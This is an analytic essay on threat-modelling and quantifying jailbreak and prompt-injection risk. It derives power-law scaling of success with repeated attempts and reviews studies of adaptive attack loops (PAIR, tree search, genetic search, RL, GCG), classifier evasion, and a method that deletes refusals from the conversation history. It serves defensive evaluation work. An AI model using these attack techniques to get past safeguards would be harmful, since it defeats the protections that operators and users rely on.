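Security engineers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how the system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Nasr and colleagues follow this principle and also give their attacker ample computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. Their results support the assumption. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

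Anthropic calls the attacker in its Opus 5 tests "deliberately permissive" and believes it has advantages that real attackers usually lack. Damianakis and Psounis use the same phrase for their attacker. They add that their numbers do not estimate real-world risk or show the most that other attackers could achieve.

The second half of that warning also applies to Anthropic's figures. Its coding test allowed many attempts, but Anthropic had tuned the attacker on earlier models before using it on Opus 5. A real attacker can buy access to Opus 5 and practise on it directly. Anthropic's point that real attackers usually don't know the deployment is also weak for a product that anyone can subscribe to.

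The right assumption depends on what the analyst wants to decide. An analyst judging whether a safeguard deserves trust should assume the strong attacker, because designs leak and a safeguard may stay in use for years. The same assumption is right where one breach could be catastrophic, as with help towards a biological weapon, because the most capable user matters more there than the typical one. But for estimating how many breaches a company should expect next year, assuming that everyone who sends it email is an expert with a cluster of processors would give a figure too high to be useful.

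The analyst should count a limit on the attacker only if the operator enforces it or can check it. An enforced cap of 50 messages an hour counts, but the hope that nobody will discover the system prompt does not. The risk of detection counts only if someone reviews the records and acts on them. The analyst should also weigh the cost of an attack against the number of targets it can reach. A day on a computing cluster may cost too much for an attack on one person's mailbox, but not if the same attack text then opens thousands of mailboxes.

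### What the threat catalogues supply

OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a new list of the top 10 risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving the model more power than it needs). Each entry describes the risk, attack scenarios and mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

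ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, goes into more detail. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each stage and by method, and adds mitigations and real cases. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 aims and 84 methods in the November 2025 version. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes scripts, also produced by the project, that stage prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. NIST's catalogue is a third option. Damianakis and Psounis say that all three organise prompt injection by threat model, delivery or goal.

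These catalogues are most useful once a draft exists. The analyst can then check whether the draft covers each entry, which is a good way to find a forgotten channel. No general catalogue can specify who can write to a particular mailbox, what counts as a breach there, or what the attacker sees after a failure.

Above all, a catalogue can't supply the attempt budget, which depends on the deployment's prices, rate limits and account checks. The table of 14 threat categories in Zhang and colleagues includes gaps in rate limits and repeated attempts to get past refusals, but it gives no number of attempts. OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption concerns wasted computing resources, but an attacker can make thousands of attempts while staying well within a sensible spending cap.

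A high rank also does not show how often an attack happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place even though recorded incidents are relatively few. There may be few attacks, or victims may not notice them.

### The two forms, filled in

The email assistant in this example is a standard product that anyone can buy, and the chatbot is open to the public. The attempt budgets are invented for illustration, and a real analysis would take them from the service's limits.

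| | Email assistant | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Text sources and their writers | Emails and attachments (anyone); requests (the user); system prompt and tool descriptions (the vendor); saved notes (the assistant, possibly after reading hostile text) | Messages and uploaded files (the user); system prompt (the vendor); web pages, if search is on (anyone, including the user) |
| Can read | The whole mailbox | The conversation and public web pages |
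| Can change | Drafts and saved notes | Nothing outside the conversation |
| Can send | Email to any address, in the user's name | Answers to the user; web requests, if search is on |
| Attacker and goal | A stranger who wants private mail or files, or a message sent in the user's name | A user who wants help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a network |
| Success test | The mail server's log shows private content going to an address the user didn't choose, or any message she didn't request | An expert finds at least one item from the list of withheld information, correct and complete enough to use, that the attacker didn't supply |
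| Knowledge | The product's design and the user's address; not her requests or her other mail | The general design and published jailbreak research; not the exact filter settings |
| Access level | Text only, on his own copy | Text only |
| Feedback from live attempts | Nothing after a failure; the stolen material or a sent message after a success | Every reply, refusal and block notice, with its timing |
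| Rehearsal | On a purchased subscription, with full replies | Unnecessary, since live attempts already give full feedback |
| Attempt budget | 5,000 in rehearsal, then 20 live emails per mailbox | 10 accounts sending 200 messages a day for 30 days, or 60,000 |

### Common errors

The analyst can use the logs to find input channels she forgot to list. She takes the complete recorded input from several ordinary sessions and matches every passage to an entry in the list of sources. Any passage without an entry came through a channel she missed.

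She can check the success test by giving the same transcripts to two reviewers who haven't spoken to each other. If they disagree about which attacks worked, the test is too vague. Rando and colleagues mention another problem, which arises when the attacker supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output looks like a breach although the attacker has gained nothing, so the chatbot's form excludes material he supplied himself.

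Another mistake is to describe one attacker and test with another. The program that writes the attacks in *On Task, Off Track* receives an accepted reference answer and the criteria for checking results, which no stranger would have. This is acceptable for finding weaknesses, and the paper discloses it, but the resulting success rate isn't that of a stranger with a web page. Comparing the tester's inputs with the knowledge row of the form makes the mismatch obvious.

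*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, because the attacker could read the user's data in the query and then choose the reply. An operator whose agent searches the open web can't rely on guarantees that exclude such tools. This mismatch is easy to overlook, but an operator can catch it in a few minutes by comparing a study's exclusions with the agent's list of tools.

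Finally, each attacker needs a separate form, but analysts sometimes merge several into one of medium strength. An entry such as "some feedback" usually signals this, because the chatbot user sees everything and the web page's author sees almost nothing.

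## Estimate how risk grows with the number of attempts

The filled-in forms give the chatbot's attacker 60,000 attempts and the email attacker 20 live emails per mailbox. To turn such a budget into a chance of success, most people start from the chance that everything fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent (the result of one doesn't change the odds for another), then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

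1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the risk is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. When the risk is small, it is close to N × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles it.

The formula is correct for one target whose p the analyst knows. It gives the wrong answer when she uses the average success rate from a test on many targets as p for each one. Suppose that attacks on ten out of a hundred targets work 10% of the time, and attacks on the other ninety never work. The average is 1%, so the formula gives about 63 compromised targets after 100 attempts on each. In fact, the ten vulnerable targets will almost certainly be compromised, and the other ninety will not.

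For a given average success rate, repeated attacks always break fewer targets when some targets are easier to break than others, because many of the successes hit targets that are already broken.

### The Opus 5 coding test

Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, in which 0.56% of attempts succeeded, shows how large the error can be. If all 40 scenarios were equally vulnerable, the probability that all 200 attempts on a scenario failed would be (1 − 0.0056)^200, or about 33%. At least one attempt would then succeed in about 27 scenarios, but the actual number was 13. The table repeats the calculation for other rows of the same test. Probes are classifiers that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

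| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken if all were equal | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 | 13 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 12 | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 24 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 | 23 |

In the last row, 17 scenarios survived all 200 attempts. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, an average scenario would have about one chance in two million of surviving that many.

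The successes may have clustered because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, or because the attempts within a scenario resembled one another. If the attacker found a text that worked and kept submitting close variants, the successes would cluster even if all the scenarios had been equally hard. The two totals in the system card are not enough to distinguish these explanations. An analyst with access to the raw results should check the count for each scenario and whether its successes came from one idea or several.

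CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern on a much weaker model. Making 25 tries raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Assuming the tries were independent, 25 tries would almost always have succeeded if every attack had a 57% chance on each try. Because the average reached only 80%, some attacks must have had a chance of about 6% or less on a single try.

The average also combined tasks that differed in harm. The mildest of the five was sending a harmless email to an untrusted address, and the worst was stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that a low success rate for large-scale data theft is no reason to ignore the risk. Estimating a separate curve for each kind of harm makes sense, since a single curve would mostly describe the easy tasks.

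### A law for unequal targets

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a whole distribution. They studied jailbreaks, so their targets are harmful requests that an attacker wants a model to answer. Each target has its own success chance θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across targets, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its height at θ is proportional to

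θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

The parameters α and β set the shape of the distribution. When α is below 1, attacks on many targets have a success probability near zero. A larger β means fewer targets are easy to break. The average success probability is α/(α + β).

The law follows in three steps. A target with chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. To get the share of all targets that survive, one multiplies this by the Beta curve and integrates over θ. The multiplication merely changes the exponent of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the product is another Beta curve and its integral has a standard form:

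share surviving = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for a whole number n, Γ(n) is the factorial of n − 1). In the third step, N becomes large and the second bracket approaches N^(−α), so that

success after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the surviving share by 10^(−α). The exponent depends only on α because targets that survive N attempts mostly have θ below about 1/N, and α determines how many such targets there are.

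Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. The table compares the exact result for these values with the short power law and the simple formula, which assumes every target has the average chance of 9.1%.

| Attempts per target | All targets equal | Unequal targets, exact | Unequal targets, short power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | −69% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 73% |
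| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 89% |

The short form gives the impossible −69% because it holds only for large N. For small budgets, an analyst should use the exact expression, which any statistics package can compute. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 in the short form also works well, and gives 9% for a single attempt here.

The curve flattens because a long run of failures is evidence that the target was one of the hard ones all along. After j failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt on the same target succeeds is α/(α + β + j). In the example, this chance starts at 9.1% and falls to about 0.4% after 100 failures and to 0.04% after 1,000, even though the target hasn't become any stronger.

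Researchers observed the power law in data before anyone derived it this way. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) repeatedly submitted harmful requests with random changes, such as shuffled letters or odd capitalisation, until the model answered. With 10,000 variants per request, this crude method succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. The success rate followed a curve close to a power law over many orders of magnitude. However, Hughes and colleagues had to fit the slope separately for each combination of model and attack, and could not say why it varied. The Beta model explains the variation as differences in α, which is the slope.

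### One target or any target

Feng and colleagues show that the simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives the exact chance of at least one success when each of the N attempts goes to a different, randomly chosen target and p is the average success rate. Differences between targets don't change the result because the attacker never retries a target that has resisted.

The Opus 5 figures suggest that an attacker who picks one of the 40 scenarios at random and attacks it 200 times has about a 33% chance of breaking it. If he instead spreads 200 attempts at random over many such scenarios and accepts any success, his chance is about 67%. The first attacker is like a thief who wants the finance director's mailbox, while the second is like one who emails everyone in the company and wants any mailbox. Sending 200 people the same email would be a different case, because the copies aren't independent attempts.

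An operator who estimates risk from live traffic also has to decide which messages to count, because most are harmless and can't produce a breach. Feng and colleagues multiply N by the fraction of messages that are attacks, so if one message in 1,000 is hostile, a million messages amount to about 1,000 attempts. The operator rarely knows that fraction well, and an error in it changes the estimate as much as the same percentage error in N would.

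### Predicting a large budget from a small test

Few testers have the resources to make thousands of attempts on every target. They could instead make 100 attempts on each and apply the simple formula to each target separately, using its observed success rate as its true chance. This accounts for differences between targets, but it can underestimate the risk for targets with no successes in those 100 attempts. Their estimated chance is zero, so the formula predicts no successes however many attempts an attacker makes.

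Feng and colleagues instead fit α and β to all the counts together, choosing the values that make the observed pattern of successes most likely. Their best method, the anchored estimator, then starts from the success rate measured after n attempts and uses the power law only for the remaining distance to N:

success after N ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α

In the running example, 26.4% of targets survive 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40, which leaves 10.5% and predicts a success rate of about 89%. The constant with the gamma functions cancels, so an error in β doesn't affect this prediction. Starting from a measured point also corrects for some of the mismatch between the real targets and a Beta curve.

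To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks against two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, on 159 harmful requests, and scored the answers with two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true success rates, then used only 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The anchored estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the shortcut by 12.04.

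That is a large improvement, but the anchored estimate still understated the risk in nine of the twelve combinations. In the worst case, it gave 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Anyone using it for a security decision should round up. Both victims are small or old models, so the estimate may not be as accurate for a current system where one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

Comparing attacks or defences by a single attempt can mislead. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One made random text changes of the kind Hughes and colleagues used. The other used ADV-LLM, a model trained to write endings that make a harmful request succeed. ADV-LLM did better on the first attempt, with a fitted average success rate of about 27%, compared with 15% for random changes. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with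 75% for ADV-LLM.

The reversal is explained by the fitted α, which is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. ADV-LLM's value is low because it breaks some requests easily and others hardly at all. Making ten times as many attempts reduces the number of requests that have not yet been broken by about 31% for ADV-LLM and 57% for the random changes. The paper says at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but its own formula implies the opposite. A developer who ranked the two attacks by their success on the first attempt would have focused on ADV-LLM, which is the less dangerous of the two when an attacker can make many attempts.

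The same law can also be used to estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires. For random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues predicted from 200 attempts that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts, and it actually took 484. Two other predictions were off by roughly 12% and 19%. The last few targets require many more attempts. In the running example, raising the success rate from 89% to 95% would mean increasing the number of attempts from 1,000 to about 6,600.

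With a fixed number of attempts, it is usually better to test more targets than to make more attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most accurately with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 targets. Anthropic's coding test instead uses 200 attempts on each of only 40 scenarios, which is understandable because building a realistic scenario takes far more work than running an attempt. Where only about one attempt in 200 succeeds, ten attempts per scenario would produce no successes in almost every scenario, so the design that worked best in the simulation needs adjusting for strong systems.

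### Figures for 2026 models

The Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection is one of the few public sources that report attack success rates at several attempt counts for many current models. The security firm Gray Swan built it from attacks that people submitted in public competitions, keeping those that worked on several models. Anthropic's system cards use two editions. The July 2026 edition has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the enlarged edition in the Claude Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column below shows what the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

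| Edition and model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all targets were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| July: Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| July: GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Enlarged: Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Enlarged: Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged: Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For the most resistant models, risk still grows almost in proportion to attempts at this scale, and rounding may explain some of the gap from the simple formula. The gap for GPT 5.6 Sol is far too large to be explained by rounding. In the enlarged edition, the risk for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

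Models can be compared only within the same edition. Opus 5 appears in both, and its 15-attempt figure is more than twice as high in the newer one. The newer edition includes attacks from later competitions. Safety classifiers were also turned on for its tests, and they passed some requests to an older model. So if one model scores 2.0% in one edition and another scores 1.0% in the other, we can't tell which is safer.

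The averages again combine different kinds of targets. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it was coding, and 0.0% when it used other tools. The tool-use figure is for an attacker who works through a fixed stock of attacks, whereas the form allows the email assistant's attacker 5,000 rehearsals on the actual product. This limits the figure's use as a starting point for the email assistant, even though the assistant also uses tools and 15 attempts is close to the form's 20 live emails.

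These figures go out of date within months. Anthropic has already replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, and the new card also covers prompt injection (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anyone analyzing a live system should use the card for the model that system runs.

### Where the law fails

The most common mistake is to count attempts as independent when they aren't. Feng and colleagues assume that each attempt draws a fresh attack text, a fresh answer and a fresh verdict. A script that sends the same text 200 times doesn't meet this assumption. In Larsen's experiment with small open models, most harmful requests got the same kind of response all 20 times, so repeating them didn't help the attacker. Suppose 200 attempts consist of ten ideas, each sent 20 times, and all copies of an idea succeed or fail together. The effective N is then ten, and at 0.56% per idea the chance of success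 is about 5%, not 67%. Attempts within one session aren't independent either.

The law also assumes that the chance of success against each target stays the same across attempts, so it underestimates an attacker who learns from failed ones. It describes only the attacker tested. Feng and colleagues say that α and β are properties of a particular attack, model, judge and set of requests, and that all predictions may change if the set of requests does. Running more attempts with a weak attacker may be a poor way to estimate the risk from a strong one.

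Anthropic's newer card has a good example, again with Opus 5 and the 40 coding scenarios. The older attacker now succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios. It scored higher than in July, probably because the classifiers passed 57% of the valid requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and broke all 40 scenarios. No curve fitted to the older attacker's results would have predicted that. Anthropic considers this attacker highly permissive too, but its results show that the 13 scenarios the older attacker couldn't break were not safe.

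Probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21% of attempts, a fivefold improvement, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. Whether this improvement is useful depends on whether an attacker can make 200 attempts.

Errors by the judge also accumulate. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly reports a success once in every 1,000 harmless answers. After 1,000 attempts per request, it will report at least one false breach for about 63% of requests, even if the system never gave a harmful answer. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In data from Feng and colleagues on random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests breached within 1,000 attempts was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other. A judge that is accurate enough for a single attempt may be useless over a thousand, so reported successes need a second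 check before anyone fits a curve to them.

Real targets don't always follow a Beta distribution either. The distribution passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations. The three that failed included the one with the worst prediction. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fit to borderline results or to too many requests on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded.

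Targets that can't be broken at all are a harder problem. Under a Beta distribution every target has some chance of falling, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100%. But a fixed rule may block a request every time, or an assistant may lack the permission that an attack needs. Feng and colleagues propose adding a fraction π of unbreakable targets, which changes the law to

success after N attempts ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α))

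The success rate then levels off at 1 − π, but π is hard to estimate from a short test. A target with a 0.1% chance of being broken on each attempt has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, and if it does, its results are the same as those of an unbreakable target. It will almost certainly be broken within 10,000 attempts.

If all 60,000 attempts in the chatbot's budget went at one forbidden request, the running example would predict a 98% chance of success. If a fifth of such requests were unbreakable and the rest followed the same curve, the figure would be 78%, yet the two cases would look nearly the same in a test of 100 attempts. The published checks of the anchored estimator extrapolate by a factor of about 10, whereas going from 100 attempts to 60,000 is a factor of 600. An analyst should therefore count a target as unbreakable only if she can name the rule or missing permission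 that makes it so, and should otherwise plan for the higher figure.

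## Establish what each side learns between attempts

The power law for repeated attempts does not account for learning between attempts, but most attack programs use the result of one attempt to choose the next. How much this helps them depends partly on whether the defender also keeps a record of the attempts.

### How an attack program searches

Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks as a loop of four steps. The program proposes attack texts, scores the results, selects the most promising, and updates whatever it uses to propose the next ones. Against the public chatbot, it might send ten versions of a forbidden request, get nine flat refusals and one partial answer, and base the next ten on the version that got the partial answer.

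Attacks based on random variation, such as the shuffled letters that Hughes and colleagues used, generate each attempt independently of earlier results. The program therefore only needs to detect when an attempt has worked.

In refinement attacks, a second language model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request to get past it. PAIR is the best-known example. Tree search attacks, such as TAP, generate several rewrites of each promising request and drop the weak ones. Since all of these requests have failed so far, comparing them requires a finer score than success or failure. Attackers usually get this score by having their own model grade the target's replies.

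Genetic search keeps a stock of past attacks and alters them to make new ones. The genetic attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses one model to propose changes and another to grade each response from 0 to 10. It selects attacks to keep for variety as well as high scores, which makes the search less likely to settle too early on one approach. The attacker can observe the agent's actions, whether the attack and the user's own task succeeded, and any error message, but not the internals of the agent's model.

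Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself. *PISmith* (2026) gives that model a reward of 1 if the target carries out the planted task and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded kinds of text more likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. When a whole batch fails, every attempt earns the same reward, so training can't favor any of them. An attacker facing a resistant model may therefore need to train against a weaker one first.

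Gradient methods such as GCG, which use the model's weights to calculate which changes would help the attack, need a lot of computation. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a 20-token ending. They also consider these methods unreliable against language models.

| Family | What the attacker keeps between attempts | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing | Whether an attempt worked |
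| Refinement by a model | Earlier texts and their results | Replies, or only "allowed" and "blocked" at a higher cost in attempts |
| Tree search | The most promising branches | A score that can rank failures |
| Genetic search | A varied stock of good attacks | A score that can rank failures |
| Reinforcement learning | Changes to the attacking model's weights | Success or failure, with some successes |
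| Gradients | The best text so far | Full access to the target's weights |

People can run the same loop by hand, and may still do it better than automated search. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a large group of human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

Hiding the replies slows attackers but does not stop them. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) let attackers see only whether a classifier had blocked each query. A version of PAIR adapted to this setting got 80% of 35 harmful requests past the classifier, using up to 9,600 queries per request. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which works through a series of intermediate targets, got 77% through, using up to 250,000 queries per request. The classifier was a prompted general-purpose model,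 and one trained for the task might have taken more queries to get past. With 60,000 attempts, the chatbot's attacker could run the full PAIR search on six requests, but could not run a full Boundary Point Jailbreaking search on even one.

The email assistant's attacker, who learns nothing from a failed live email, has to run these loops in rehearsal.

### Three Anthropic models under automated attack

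*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. Uncensored open models carried out the attacks, so refusals by the attacker didn't limit them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

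| Attack | Uses feedback | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Refinement (PAIR) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed disguises included ciphers, requests split into parts, and stock role-play. Franco applied six of them to every request, making 46,956 attempts per model. Of those attempts, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5.

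The table makes the disguises look weaker than they are, because it counts each disguised prompt separately but counts a whole refinement or tree search once, however many prompts it sends (up to 96 for PAIR). Even if every success fell on a different request, the disguises broke no more than 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5. Feedback still gives a large advantage. Tree search's success rate per request against Opus 4.8 was at least eight times that of the disguises, compared with fifty times using the table's rates.

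Franco credits nearly all the successes to adaptive attacks. That is consistent with the Fable 5 results, where the two methods that use feedback produced 92% of successes. For Opus 4.8 they produced 76%, and the higher figure in Franco's summary includes persuasion, which uses no feedback. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as a full tree search. An operator of Fable 5.1 therefore gains little by hiding refusals from attackers, because the rewording doesn't depend on seeing them.

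The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also returned an empty reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts. Among attempts that got a non-empty reply, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (10.1% and 9.7%), so much of Fable 5's apparent resistance to tree search came from its empty replies.

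The first step of the tree search produced just over half of its successes against both Fable models, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third step. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 came mostly in the first two of its twelve possible steps. Franco concludes that further refinement helps an attacker little.

### Fifteen rounds against a model that starts afresh

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found that trying again helped attackers much more. In each of their benchmark's 21 scenarios, the defending model has a task, the attacker writes a piece of text, and a program checks the defender's output. In one scenario, the defender decides whether to accept a conference paper, and the attacker writes the authors' reply to the reviewers. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose input contains a previous user's password. The defenders have no tools, so the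 programs only check their written output for forbidden content or decisions.

A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends when the attacker first succeeds. The attacker, also a language model, sees its earlier texts, the defender's replies and the checker's findings. The defender sees only its instructions and the current text. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. There were five battles for each scenario and pairing, or 945 in all. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by each round.

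| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Attackers won three battles in the first round but 32 in the next two rounds combined, which suggests that seeing one reply helped them a great deal. If every round had been an independent attempt at the first round's success rate, they would have won about 5% of battles by round 15, less than half the actual figure. The same formula overstated the risk in Anthropic's coding test, but it understated the risk here because learning outweighed the differences between targets. The overall share of battles won was still rising at round 15, although it had nearly levelled off for Opus.

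The totals depend on the success checks. Thirty of the 108 wins came from a scenario in which the defender drafts replies to support tickets and must not include a certain referral code. A reply to the attacker's own ticket counted, even though no other customer would see it. A broader check, which also counts secrets that a model repeats while refusing, raises the total to 152. Excluding approvals of code that may have been repaired lowers it to 97. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, instead of 7.9% to 16.8%. The first-round range was 0% to 1% in both versions.

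The defenders also failed in different scenarios. In a follow-up with 60 battles per defender, Opus gave up the password in 30 and never accepted the paper, while Gemini gave up the password in 3 and accepted the paper in 26. Adding a paragraph that told defenders to distrust late additions contradicting the main text reduced attackers' wins across six scenarios from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In two scenarios, it stopped every attack that relied on invented authority, but it made no difference in the password scenario.

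The choice of attacker also mattered. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. Together, all three attackers found about twice as many distinct successful texts as the best one alone, in three times as many battles. The software around the model mattered too. In an open competition where every entry ran on the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the contestants' defences.

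### What memory was worth to each side

Jain and colleagues measured what the attacker gains from its record by running 36 battles in which it could see past attempts and 36 in which it couldn't. Attackers with the record won 13 battles, while those without it won none in up to 540 attempts. The approved code may have been repaired in two of the 13 wins, but even without those two, a gap of 11 to 0 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

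However, removing the record erased the checker's findings as well as the attacker's memories of the defender. The attacker also couldn't tell which ideas it had already used, so it may have sent much the same text 15 times. Random variation avoids this repetition by forcing every attempt to differ, so the zero is weak evidence about attackers who vary their texts without learning from them.

Another test gave the memory to the defender by keeping all the rounds in one conversation. The attacker won 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) against defenders that started fresh and 17 of 54 (31.5%) against defenders that could see the earlier rounds. With so few battles, the 95% ranges are wide, at roughly 44% to 70% and 21% to 45%.

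Nearly all of the improvement came from the scenario where the defender extracts tasks from a meeting transcript. The attacker's wins there fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18, while they fell from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the conference scenario. Because the results varied this much, the average drop of 26 points doesn't reliably predict how much memory would help a particular system. Memory can help a model recognise a trick it has already seen, but it probably helps less if the trick deceived the model the first time.

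In this test the attacker's instructions wrongly described a defender without memory. When Jain and colleagues rewrote them for a defender with memory, the attacker's wins fell further, to 8 of 54. The new instructions also did badly against defenders without memory, winning 2 of 54, so they were probably worse instructions overall. A better-prepared attacker might win considerably more than 8.

The result also assumes the attacker stays in the same conversation. If he can open a new session whenever he likes, he can return the defender to the forgetful condition.

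### Why the studies disagree about further rounds

The choice of targets partly explains when attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios to be neither hopeless nor easy, so that attacks could succeed gradually. Franco used a broad list of requests without adjusting their difficulty. When targets vary in difficulty, successes can come early even if the attacker is learning.

The attackers' goals also differed. Many of Jain and colleagues' attackers needed an exact result, such as a particular value in a particular field, and seeing a near miss helps an attacker correct it. Franco's attackers needed any answer harmful enough to convince the judges.

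Franco's design also misses some late successes. The tree search stops after three steps, so it can't show what a fourth would add. PAIR could run for twelve steps, but it stopped whenever its own scorer reported a success, and in attacks on Opus 4.8 the judges confirmed only 15.5% of those reports. At that rate, about 1,800 of its 4,346 searches ended on an answer that wasn't a breach. A real attacker who read those answers would have continued, and another step might have produced a breach.

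An analyst should plot confirmed successes by round on her own system, because neither study gives a number of rounds that she can simply adopt. She should also let the search continue after a false success. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the result is a lower bound.

### Deleting the refusals

An attacker who starts a new conversation loses any progress he made in the old one. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove only the refusals and keep the rest of the conversation. With many services that sell access to a model, the customer's program is expected to send the whole conversation with each new message. The program can therefore leave out an exchange in which the model refused, and the model continues as if it had never refused. The attacker keeps a short summary of what he tried and why it failed.

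Novikova and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which mattered. The table gives the share of harmful tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeded, with at most 20 queries per run.

| Failed exchanges removed from the target's view | What the attacker keeps about them | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A short summary | 51.1% |
| Yes | The judge's explanation of each failure | 48.3% |
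| Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No | A short summary | 35.6% |

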